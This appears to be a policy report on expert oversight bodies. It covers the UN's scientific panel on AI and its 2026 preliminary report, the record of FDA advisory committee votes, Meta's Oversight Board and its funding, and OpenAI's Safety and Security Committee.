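
António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened a temporary group, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, in 2023 to study how countries could cooperate in governing AI. Its final report in 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. That September, UN members agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital cooperation. Few advisory bodies have had such a clear result, although member states made the decision, not the Secretary-General who had asked for the advice.

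The compact left the details open. In February 2025 the United Nations (2025) circulated a paper on the panel's possible scope, functions and governance, and Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that followed. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the main dispute in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose link to the panel through which they could give administrative guidance. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

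The two sides agreed more easily on keeping big technology companies at a distance. They also wanted to limit the UN's role, because its agencies compete for donors and for control of digital policy. According to Oweke, governments were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted to use staff from across the UN instead. But the office coordinates the secretariat, with help from other agencies.

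The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote on 26 August 2025. It restricts the panel to non-military AI. The panel must produce one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. The panel can also publish briefs on particular themes, set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear members' views.

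The resolution has no rules on how the panel should weigh evidence, settle disagreements or approve a text. At the IPCC (the climate panel) and a similar body on biodiversity, a plenary of governments decides such rules. Oweke writes that UN members could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The panel therefore had a lot of freedom, but had to invent its procedures while writing its first report.

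### How the UN chose the members

The selection had four steps.

1. **Open call.** From 25 September to 31 October 2025, anyone in the world could apply. Applications came from more than 140 countries, and candidates had to disclose their conflicts of interest.
2. **Review.** The UN assessed candidates on their expertise in AI and related fields. It then considered the mix of disciplines, regions and genders, and gave "due consideration" to people whom governments had nominated.
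3. **Recommendation.** Guterres sent the General Assembly a list of 40 names.
4. **Appointment.** The General Assembly voted on the whole list on 12 February 2026.

About one applicant in 65 succeeded. The selection was less open than the call for applications because, in its account of the review, the UN does not say who read the applications or how those readers weighed expertise against balance.

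The table compares the main rules with the result, using the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Balanced geographic representation | 37 nationalities, from all five UN regions |
| Gender balance | 19 women and 21 men |
| At most two members of one nationality or affiliation | Two each from the United States, China and Germany, and one from every other country represented |
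| A three-year term | 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 |
| One co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country | Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize |

Seven members are from sub-Saharan Africa, more than twice as many as on the panel for Bengio's safety report. But some members work outside their home countries. Eight hold posts at American universities, although the UN lists only two as American. Hoda Heidari of Iran is at Carnegie Mellon, for example, and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal is at Princeton. They may know their home countries well, but they do not face the shortages of computing power and research money that many researchers there do.

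### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which had requested the recorded vote, and Paraguay opposed the list. The US representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Six months earlier, however, the United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote.

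The United States objected to the panel itself, but the two Americans still became members. This is an advantage of appointing individuals, since the safety report's panel lost its American nominee when the United States left.

Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Member states had to accept or reject all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not vote against him alone. Its representative said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions and was involved in "managing a leading State-owned bank". According to the UN's biography, he is managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, so he runs one area of the bank's work rather than the whole bank. He also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, which supports Ukraine's broader point about his ties.

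Britain voted for the list and asked the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

### Three months to write a report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and had to have a report ready for the Global Dialogue in early July. The UN had described this as the panel's first annual report. The panel decided it had time only for a preliminary report, and the first comprehensive one is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

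Bengio explained the process to the General Assembly on 19 June, in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members chose seven themes, from the science of AI to child safety, and each member ranked the working groups they wanted to join. Every group had a volunteer who kept it on schedule but had no extra say over the content. All members could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings.

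In April the panel met for three days in Madrid, where it agreed on the report's structure and set up a small editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. Most members then had two or three meetings a week. The panel held more than 60 virtual meetings in all, and Ressa said it wrote the text in about a month and a half. According to Citizen Portal, a UN official told reporters that members are not paid for this work.

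In Madrid the members also discussed what to do if one of them strongly opposed a conclusion. They decided that everyone would review the finished text and either sign off or have their disagreement stated at the end of the report, so no single member could block it. Nobody recorded a disagreement, which Bengio attributed to negotiation.

UN staff helped the panel, which matters because governments had wanted to limit the UN's influence. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) names three people from United Nations University who helped draft and edit it. They answered to the panel on content and to the university on administration. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN system, such as its human rights office and its telecommunications agency.

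The report mainly warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. It also describes how concentrated the technology is, with 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. It discusses benefits in medicine, farming and education, and notes that most AI systems work poorly in most languages. It argues that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence to act but may get it only when it is too late.

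Ressa told the General Assembly that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Forty people who must agree tend to drop or soften the most contested claims. This makes the remaining warnings harder to dismiss, but a reader cannot tell how much more or less worried some members were.

### Evidence without recommendations

Several governments wanted recommendations as well as evidence. At the June meeting, the bloc of developing countries asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped the report's recommendations would be practical. India wanted the panel to keep strictly to its mandate and to give opportunities as much attention as risks. Bengio replied that the panel made no recommendations because they would quickly politicise it. He said its job was to establish the facts, and governments could then apply their own values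 at the Global Dialogue.

Reporters questioned this position when the panel released the report on 1 July. One asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine new models before their release. Another pointed out that climate scientists had described a danger for decades without getting enough action, and that many had then started to tell governments what to do. Bengio answered that when facts and preferences mix, "the truth gets distorted", according to the United Nations transcript. He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. He added that he and Ressa take part in policy debates outside the panel.

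It is a reasonable division of labour, but less clear-cut than Bengio suggested. At the same briefing, Ressa described the report as "very firm" that regulators should concentrate on the design of systems that spread and target content, not on individual posts. That is close to a recommendation, and choosing what to describe also involves judgement. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the report defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. He thinks the panel tried to be neutral but ended up obscuring who is accountable, even though the report elsewhere traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

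The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, only five days after the report's release. South Korea had asked to see the report in advance so that delegations could prepare. The UN expected more than 30 panel members to attend, and El Salvador, which chaired the meeting with Estonia, had said the organisers were looking for ways to include them in the thematic discussions. In *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, an account by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Bengio says that commercial and geopolitical interests largely determine how AI develops, and calls for "a coordinated international and democratic approach".

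The report's first official use was therefore as background for a discussion. The Dialogue cannot make rules, and the chairs of the 2026 meeting only had to write a summary. The 2027 meeting in New York matters more because its chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The panel's next annual report is supposed to inform them. The General Assembly can decide during its 2027-28 session whether to continue the panel's terms of reference, well before the current members' terms end.

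### The dispute over independence

Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and keep that disclosure up to date, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. Members also promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. When the European Union asked in June how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, Ressa said that it limited who could attend its meetings and see its documents, and that members were "very transparent" about undue influence "among the panel".

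On 8 July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that trust was not enough and that the panel should publish its methods, its members' interests and the terms of its funding. They had no evidence that anyone had captured the panel and did not question its members' integrity. Oweke had already raised a related concern about members who work for technology companies. The UN's documents support some of these criticisms better than others.

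| Criticism | What the UN's documents show |
|---|---|
| Four members work mainly for large American technology companies (Oweke) | Correct. They work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce |
| The report names donors but gives no amounts or conditions (Tucker and colleagues) | Correct. It thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money and help in kind, without separating the two |
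| It is unclear whether governments can filter the text (Tucker and colleagues) | The resolution includes no step for government approval, and the UN says that it does not review or approve the findings |
| The panel's mandate is explicitly to record disagreement as well as consensus (Tucker and colleagues) | The report describes the mandate this way, but the resolution does not mention disagreement |
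| Nothing separates the scientific work from the secretariat (implied by Tucker and colleagues' call for a firewall) | Partly correct. Drafting staff answer to the panel on content, but a UN office with its own policy role coordinates the secretariat |

Tucker and colleagues also misquote the report in a way that affects their argument. They quote it as saying that "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members disagreed with something. The report's wording is that no member "is expected to endorse every single point", which leaves open whether anyone disagreed. Their underlying complaint still holds, because letting members dissent at the end, as the safety report does in footnotes, doesn't show the differences they have already negotiated away. The panel did better on economics, where Ressa said it acknowledged in the report that it could not reach confident conclusions.

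They also objected that the report gives too much prominence to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risk, which some of the panel's best-known members research, and too little to the harm that existing systems do. The executive summary does cover sexual deepfakes, chatbot users' mental health and the unequal effects of AI, so the complaint about balance is debatable. The complaint about method is stronger, because Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel had picked the themes most pressing for policy but did not explain how it had decided which those were.

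The report warns about developers assessing their own systems, but it relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. One example is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The panel may have had little choice, since outsiders see mostly what the companies share, but it could have marked which findings depended on company data and explained how far it trusted those findings.

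One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had herself served on the High-Level Advisory Body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, had received grants from the Omidyar Network. The article disclosed both ties at the end. The UN report discloses less, because its list of members gives their countries but not their employers.

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. According to the newspaper, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest.

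The UN's published documents neither confirm these ties nor rule them out. They name the panel's four donors, but not the organisations that fund its members' research institutes. No member's biography lists a job at OpenAI or Anthropic, but the biographies are only two or three sentences long and would not mention a grant or an investment. Acknowledging a conflict is not an admission of bias, and the resolution tells candidates to disclose conflicts without barring those who have them.

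The acknowledgement is still awkward for the UN. If members had already declared these interests, the UN could have published them with the report in July. If they had not, a newspaper found interests that the UN's disclosure system had missed.

Tucker and colleagues describe how other scientific bodies handle declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues prefer the European Medicines Agency's approach, together with rules on when a member must step aside. Full publication might put off some good candidates, especially those with complicated finances, but the UN had 2,600 applicants for 40 places, so losing a few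 would probably do little harm.

Their other proposal is for donors to pay into a common fund, so that nobody can connect a government's money with a particular piece of work. Spain shows why this might help. It co-led the negotiations, offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting and gave support, and one of the 40 members is Spanish. There is no sign that Spain received anything in return, and the panel needed outside money because the resolution required the UN to support it within existing resources. In his June briefing, Bengio asked governments to fund more meetings like the one in Madrid.

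### The same people on several bodies

Bengio, who has also advised British government programmes, is the clearest case of an expert who serves on several bodies. He takes part in the UN panel, and Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates its secretariat, has represented the UN on the expert panel for Bengio's safety report.

Other members have advised their own governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for Japan's Cabinet Office, and Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind was on a French commission on generative AI. Some members are linked to other advisory work through their employers. Qinghua Lu works for Australia's national science agency, as does Liming Zhu, the Australian nominee for the safety report. Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, co-chairs the AI for Good Global Commission, according to Common Dreams.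 People could easily confuse that commission with the scientific panel. The UN's telecommunications agency helped to convene it, and its first meeting was due to take place in Geneva the day after the Global Dialogue ended. Its members include several technology executives.

Shared members can save a lot of work. Britain asked in June how the UN panel would avoid duplicating the safety report, and Ressa replied that the panel had "relied upon" that report's summary of AI's effects and risks. 40 people could hardly have covered the whole subject in a month and a half without it. Bengio can also divide topics between the two reports. For instance, the UN panel's working groups on human rights and the environment can cover topics that the 2026 safety report dropped.

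Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because the UN panel drew on the safety report and a mistake in one could pass into the other. The UN panel has some protection against this, since Bengio is one of 40 members and cannot overrule the others, although he can on the safety report. The panel's members also include specialists in fields such as children's rights, philosophy and physics, who may question what AI researchers take for granted. For sections that depend on the safety report, the panel could also ask reviewers who had no part in that report to check the original studies.

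Serving on several bodies also takes up members' time. An expert with two or three UN meetings a week, a research group to run and a national committee to chair may have little time left to read drafts closely. There seems to be no published count of how many of the 40 members advise other bodies on AI, but the UN could probably produce one from the professional interests that members already have to declare.

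## How often the US drug regulator follows its advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, has a much longer advisory record than the UN panel or the company boards. Its committees of outside experts vote in public on specific questions, and researchers have matched hundreds of those votes to the agency's later decisions. The UN panel has published one preliminary report. Most company boards left only a few pieces of advice that outsiders can compare with what happened next, and Axon's board left one recorded vote.

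### One drug's route through a committee

The FDA has 31 standing advisory committees, and for medicines it can choose whether to consult one and whether to follow its advice, according to RAPS's *FDA's adcomm process needs reform, researchers say* ("adcomm" is industry shorthand for "advisory committee"). In July 2026 it consulted one about RP1, a modified virus that the company Replimune developed to treat advanced melanoma. The FDA had already rejected RP1 twice.

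The FDA appoints the committee members, including scientists, doctors and consumer representatives, and can add temporary members who know the relevant disease. Before a meeting, members report any financial interests that the decision could affect. The FDA can exclude a member with a conflict, or grant a waiver if it needs that person's expertise. A 2007 law limited how many members could have conflicts, and the level of conflicts stayed low after Congress lifted the limit in 2012, according to BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees* (2019).

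The company and the FDA's staff each write a briefing paper, and the FDA publishes both before the meeting. In their paper on RP1, the staff suggested that Replimune's statistical method had inflated the number of patients who responded to the drug. The company's shares fell by about 38%, according to Carey in *Replimune's rollercoaster*.

At the meeting both sides present their evidence, and members of the public can speak. Most of these speakers want the FDA to approve the drug. HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval* (2025) describes a study of 161 meetings, 155 of which had public speakers.

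The members then vote on a question that the FDA writes. For RP1, the FDA asked whether the trial results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful", and the committee voted 10-3 that they were (Carey, *Replimune's RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*). A member could have voted yes and still doubted that the FDA should approve the drug. The vote did not bind the agency, but a week later the FDA (2026) announced that it had approved RP1.

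### What two studies found

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared 376 votes from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA did next. Of these votes, 271 were about new drugs or devices, 78 were about new uses for existing products, and 27 were about safety measures such as adding a warning or withdrawing a product (Brennan, 2019, *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*).

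The FDA went against its advisory committees 83 times, or in 22% of cases. It was stricter than the committee in 62 of these and more lenient in 21, mostly because the committees gave far more favourable than unfavourable advice. The FDA departed from 23% of favourable recommendations and 19% of unfavourable ones, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019).

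Some of the disagreements were only delays. The FDA did not at first approve 48 new products that a committee had supported, but it later approved 29 of them. The FDA can ask a company for more data and wait, whereas a committee has to vote on the evidence it has.

The FDA followed its committees least often on safety. It went against 13 of the 27 safety votes, and in 12 of those cases it did not take the recommended measure within a year.

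Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They could compare 298 votes with a later decision, and by November 2022 the FDA had acted in line with 262 of them (88%). They found much more agreement on safety votes (23 of 26) than a study of earlier years had, but they also left out devices and gave the FDA more time to act.

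The overall rates hide a large difference between favourable and unfavourable votes, which depends on when researchers stop counting.

| Votes and cut-off | FDA agreed after a favourable vote | FDA agreed after an unfavourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and devices, 2008-2015, within a year (Zhang and colleagues) | About 77% | About 81% |
| New drugs, 2010-2021, within a year (Daval and colleagues) | 127 of 149 (85%) | 58 of 66 (88%) |
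| New drugs, 2010-2021, by November 2022, without votes that a later vote replaced (Daval and colleagues) | 142 of 147 (97%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The fall from 88% to 67% may partly reflect new evidence rather than the FDA overruling its committees, because a company whose drug gets a negative vote can run another trial and apply again. Among the drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, which is long enough for new evidence to appear.

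But the FDA rarely asked the committee to look at that evidence. Committees voted a second time on only eight drugs in 12 years. They changed from no to yes on six of these, and the FDA approved all eight. For most of the other drugs it approved after a negative vote, nobody knows whether the advisers would also have changed their minds.

### Why agreement does not measure influence

The FDA could often agree with an advisory committee without being influenced by it. For example, its staff might privately decide on 100 drugs before the committee meets, and the committee might then vote the same way on 88 of them. If the FDA followed its staff every time, the agreement rate would be 88%.

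Now suppose that the committee disagrees with the staff about 22 drugs, and the FDA follows the committee on ten of them. The FDA's decisions match the committee's advice on those ten and on the 78 undisputed drugs, so the rate is again 88%. But this time the committee has changed ten decisions, almost half of the 22 it could have changed. A researcher could only distinguish the two cases by knowing what the FDA would have done without the committee.

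Daval and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the FDA's decisions match its committees' advice, but do not claim to know which is right. The FDA may often find its advisers convincing, the advisers may be good at predicting what it was going to do anyway, or it may organise committees to favour the decision it wants. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to follow a committee whose members largely agreed with one another, but this does not settle the question. A united committee may be more persuasive, or the evidence may have been so clear that FDA staff had already reached the same view.

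A committee can also influence a decision that these studies count as a disagreement. For example, the FDA might approve a drug against a committee's advice but add a warning in response to members' comments.

RP1 is a better test than most because the staff's doubts were public before the vote. *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug* (Gardner, 2026) reported that the panel disputed the staff's arguments. The FDA then approved the drug, which it had rejected as recently as April, so the committee plausibly changed the outcome.

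However, the FDA's leadership had also changed since April, and the new leaders may already have wanted to approve the drug. BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms, but to what end* quoted a former FDA official who said, shortly before the meeting, that the committee had only four standing members. If that was still true on the day, the FDA had added at least nine of the 13 voters for that meeting. There is no evidence that it chose them for their opinions, but picking most of the voters would have given it the opportunity.

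### Aducanumab

The best-known case of the FDA overriding a committee is its June 2021 approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Ten of the 11 committee members had voted against the drug, and several members resigned in protest after the approval, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, told the *New York Times* that the approval might be "the worst approval decision that the FDA has made" in his memory.

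The committee had considered whether Biogen's trials showed that the drug slowed patients' decline, and most members thought they did not. The FDA then approved the drug on a different ground, arguing that it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and that this was reasonably likely to help them. The FDA had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. An agency that writes the committee's question can therefore also base its decision on a different question if it does not like the committee's answer.

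The resignations did not reverse the approval. But unlike Axon's former members, who had signed non-disclosure agreements, the members who resigned could fully explain their reasons, because the trial data, the discussion and the vote were already public.

Aducanumab is presumably one of the eight new drugs in Daval and colleagues' study that the FDA approved within a year of a negative vote. The agreement rate gives the decision on aducanumab the same weight as one on a routine painkiller, so a high rate is compatible with a few very damaging decisions. Kesselheim, one of the study's four authors, had an obvious interest in the subject, but the data came from public documents that anyone can check.

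Sometimes the FDA overrides a vote because it has information the committee lacked. In 2019 members voted 8-5 to wait for a larger trial of the cancer drug selinexor, but the FDA had seen confidential early data from that trial and approved the drug. One committee member still objected that the FDA should have waited until the data were public, and several blood specialists thought the evidence was too weak.

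### Fewer meetings, then a partial revival

The FDA began consulting its drug committees less often well before the recent changes. The committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021, so studies of how often the FDA follows its committees cover a shrinking share of its decisions.

The decline became steeper in 2025 under a new commissioner, Marty Makary. By September, the FDA had held seven advisory committee meetings since President Trump's return to office, compared with 22 in the same period a year earlier, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. In 2022, Makary had called it "a slap in the face to science" when the agency approved a Covid booster for children without consulting its vaccine committee.

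That month George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said the agency wanted to "get away" from meetings about individual drugs. He said they took a great deal of work and were redundant now that the FDA published its letters telling companies why it had turned down their products. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, replied that the agency holds meetings to get advice before it makes a decision, while the letters explain decisions it has already made. The letters would also not help in a case like aducanumab, because the FDA sends them only when it declines to approve a product.

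Tidmarsh soon denied proposing to abandon the meetings, and the health department said the FDA would decide case by case, according to BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms*. Even so, no committee discussed a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026, as BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* reported.

Makary also convened panels of scientists who shared his views. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, attended one on hormone replacement therapy and said the public had no chance to review the papers or comment on them.

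The FDA also seemed to follow its committees less in 2025. The investment bank Jefferies counted seven committee reviews that year and found that the FDA went against the committee in three of them, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. But seven reviews is a very small sample, and if the underlying rate were still 16%, the FDA would go against three or more by chance about 9% of the time.

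The committees met more often after Makary resigned in May 2026, because the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, wanted more meetings, but their advice did not necessarily improve. In July a panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids) despite a lack of good evidence that they were safe or useful, according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026). The result suited the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Before the panel met, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

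On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a national campaign to recruit more committee members. But Diamantas resigned effective 4 December, and the health department named Sara Brenner to replace him, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). The law requires the committees to meet in public but lets the agency decide whether to call a meeting about a drug, so the revival may end once the people who wanted it have left.

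### How far the comparison applies to AI

The FDA's committees can be studied because they meet in public, their briefing papers are published before a decision, and their recorded votes on written questions can be compared with the FDA's dated decisions. None of the company AI boards combined these features, and they handled far fewer cases. An AI company could copy the written question and recorded vote without giving its advisers more power. It could improve on the FDA by recording its provisional decision before the advisers met and publishing it later, which would show how often their advice changed the decision.

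The FDA does not have to explain why it rejects its committees' advice, a weakness they share with most AI boards. Public interest groups and industry representatives have asked it to give its reasons, according to Citeline's *Advisory Committees*.

The FDA's agreement rate of 80% or 90% is a poor guide to how often an AI company would follow its advisers. The FDA judges other companies' products and earns nothing from their sales, whereas OpenAI and Axon asked for advice about products they hoped to sell. A drug company must also run trials and get permission before selling a new medicine, but an AI company can often release a product without anyone's approval and change it the following week, so its advisers may have no fixed product to vote on.

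The questions also differ. A drug committee can usually argue about a measured effect in a defined group of patients. Axon's members had to predict how thousands of police departments would behave, and OpenAI's had to judge how much emotional dependence on a chatbot is acceptable. Experts may be more divided on such questions, and the FDA was most likely to overrule its committees when they were divided.

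## Oversight boards, board committees, auditors and one-off expert groups

The FDA's committees and the AI boards can only advise, but some other bodies have more power. Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to take down a post, a committee of OpenAI's directors can delay a new model, and a trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Auditors and temporary expert groups lack these powers, but they can do work that a part-time advisory committee often does badly.

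### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board, whose members do not work for the company, to review its decisions about what people may post. The Board began hearing cases in 2020. It assesses whether a decision fits Meta's policies, values and human rights commitments, then upholds or overturns it. Standard cases get an in-depth review and urgent ones a rapid review. The Board also issues short decisions on cases where Meta reversed its decision after the Board had picked them. All of these decisions bind Meta, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

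In September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove deepfakes (realistic AI-generated fakes) of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner from Facebook (Constantin, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, 2026). Meta had decided to leave the councillor's video up, but the Board overturned that decision because the video contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, 2026). Meta had to comply with the removal order but could refuse the nine recommendations the Board also made.

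The Board therefore makes binding decisions about individual posts but only advises on the rules behind them. Removing one fake does little to stop similar ones unless Meta changes its policy or its detection software. The Board also rules on content, not on the AI models Meta builds, so it is a better example of how to give outsiders binding power than of how to oversee an AI developer.

Meta can also ask the Board for an opinion on a policy before acting. In November 2025 the Board agreed to advise on whether and how Meta should expand Community Notes beyond the United States. The feature lets users add context to misleading posts. But Meta had already announced in January 2025 that notes would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States, and the Board could only criticise the haste of that decision afterwards.

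The Oversight Board can publish criticism without an invitation. In October, its co-chairs issued a statement about Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account, the Brazilian elections and other upcoming elections (Oversight Board, 2026). OpenAI's well-being council has no stated right to publish criticism uninvited.

### The trust that pays for the Board

Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, so the company cannot take money back after a ruling it dislikes. Meta put in an initial $130 million in 2019. The trust is close to the indirect funding that Schuett and colleagues recommended for ethics boards. It gives the Board more protection than DeepMind's reviewers had, because those reviewers depended on a yearly budget from the unit they reviewed.

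However, a trust cannot make Meta pay again when the money runs low. Meta reduced the Board's funding in 2026 and reportedly planned further cuts for 2027 and 2028, according to techyes' *Meta gives oversight board 13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. Meta then agreed to add $13 million, a figure that MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* attributes to Reuters. The Board's co-chair, Carozza, welcomed the money in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, writing that it would secure the Board's operations through 2028 and that Meta had renewed its promise to respond publicly to recommendations. Platformer's report suggests that Meta may still stop paying after that.

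The board needs money from Meta every few years, and its members know this when they rule on Meta's conduct. The board is therefore only partly independent of Meta, though there is no evidence that this has softened its decisions, and the October statement suggests it has not silenced the members.

### What Meta counts as "implemented"

Meta responds to the Board's recommendations within 60 days and reports on its progress twice a year. By the end of 2025 it had responded to 326 of them, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026).

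The best-known figure for what happened next comes from the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The Board had made 317 recommendations since 2021, and 74% of them were "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". MediaPost shortened a similar figure to the claim that Meta had implemented about 75%. That is much stronger, because the Board's total combines three different outcomes:

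- Meta changed something after the Board's advice;
- Meta has started work on a change but has not finished it;
- Meta says it was already doing what the Board recommended.

Only the first is a completed change, and Meta might have made it anyway. The last may show that the Board and the company agree, but it is not evidence that the Board influenced anyone. The FDA's agreement rates have the same problem.

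A recommendation that Meta marks "complete" may be only partly implemented. In the appendix to its report for the second half of 2025, Meta gives each recommendation two labels. One describes how far the company intends to go, such as "implementing in part" or "assessing feasibility", and the other describes the state of the work, such as "in progress" or "complete". When a recommendation is labelled both "implementing in part" and "complete", Meta has done as much of it as it intends to do. All eight of the transparency recommendations that Meta marked complete in that period were also labelled "implementing in part".

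One of the eight recommendations concerned CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists used to track how posts spread before Meta closed the tool. The Board wanted Meta to give former users access to its replacement, the Meta Content Library, within three weeks of their applications. It would consider this achieved when Meta shared a full list of the people and organisations that had used CrowdTangle and how long each had waited, with at least 75% of the waits being three weeks or less. Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy, and described a new application portal instead. It then marked the recommendation complete and said it would provide no further updates.

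A companion recommendation asked Meta to make sure the replacement was as good as the old tool. The Board would consider this done when at least 75% of surveyed users said they could reasonably continue their research, with the first results due by early 2025. Meta also marked this recommendation complete, though its update described conversations with users and a public list of improvements but no survey.

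In other cases Meta did what the Board asked, but in fewer places. The Board had recommended that Meta publish figures on account restrictions by region and country. Meta considered the recommendation complete after publishing them for the European Union, where it already files such reports under the Digital Services Act. Meta may therefore have published these figures partly because of European law.

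Meta may have good reasons for some of these choices. A list of named researchers is sensitive, and a company can achieve a recommendation's purpose without passing the Board's exact test. But a reader who sees only the word "complete" would not know that the Board had set a test.

The appendix lists 89 recommendations. Meta had completed 21, was working on 49, classed 17 as long-term and planned no further updates on two. These numbers show how much of the recent work was unfinished, but they cannot replace the 74% figure because the appendix leaves out most of the recommendations Meta has answered over the years.

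Some advice led to measurable changes. After the Board's guidance, Meta began to tell users more specifically when it had removed their content because a government had reported it as illegal. Turner, writing for Meta, reported that by the company's own measurement, notification rates rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, and came close to 100% for content restricted under local law.

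Outsiders can question Meta's labels only because the company has to answer in public and the Board often states its test in advance. They can't do the same for most company AI boards. An AI company could copy just one feature of the Oversight Board model, the duty to respond in public. This would demand less of the company than binding rulings and would make ignored advice much easier to find.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

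OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of directors, not advisers. In its 2024 update on safety and security practices, OpenAI named four members: Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who chairs the committee; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The company's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The committee, together with the full board, can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with safety concerns.

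Like the members of an advisory committee, the safety committee's four members come from outside OpenAI's management. But the safety committee had the authority to delay a product on safety grounds, whereas OpenAI's well-being council could only object to the plan for erotica in ChatGPT. Directors also have legal duties to the organisation they govern, which advisers normally do not have.

It is less clear whether the four could stop a release if the other directors objected. OpenAI said the committee exercises this power "along with the full board", but an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025) reported simply that the four-person panel could halt a release it found unsafe. Kolter said the panel's concerns ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

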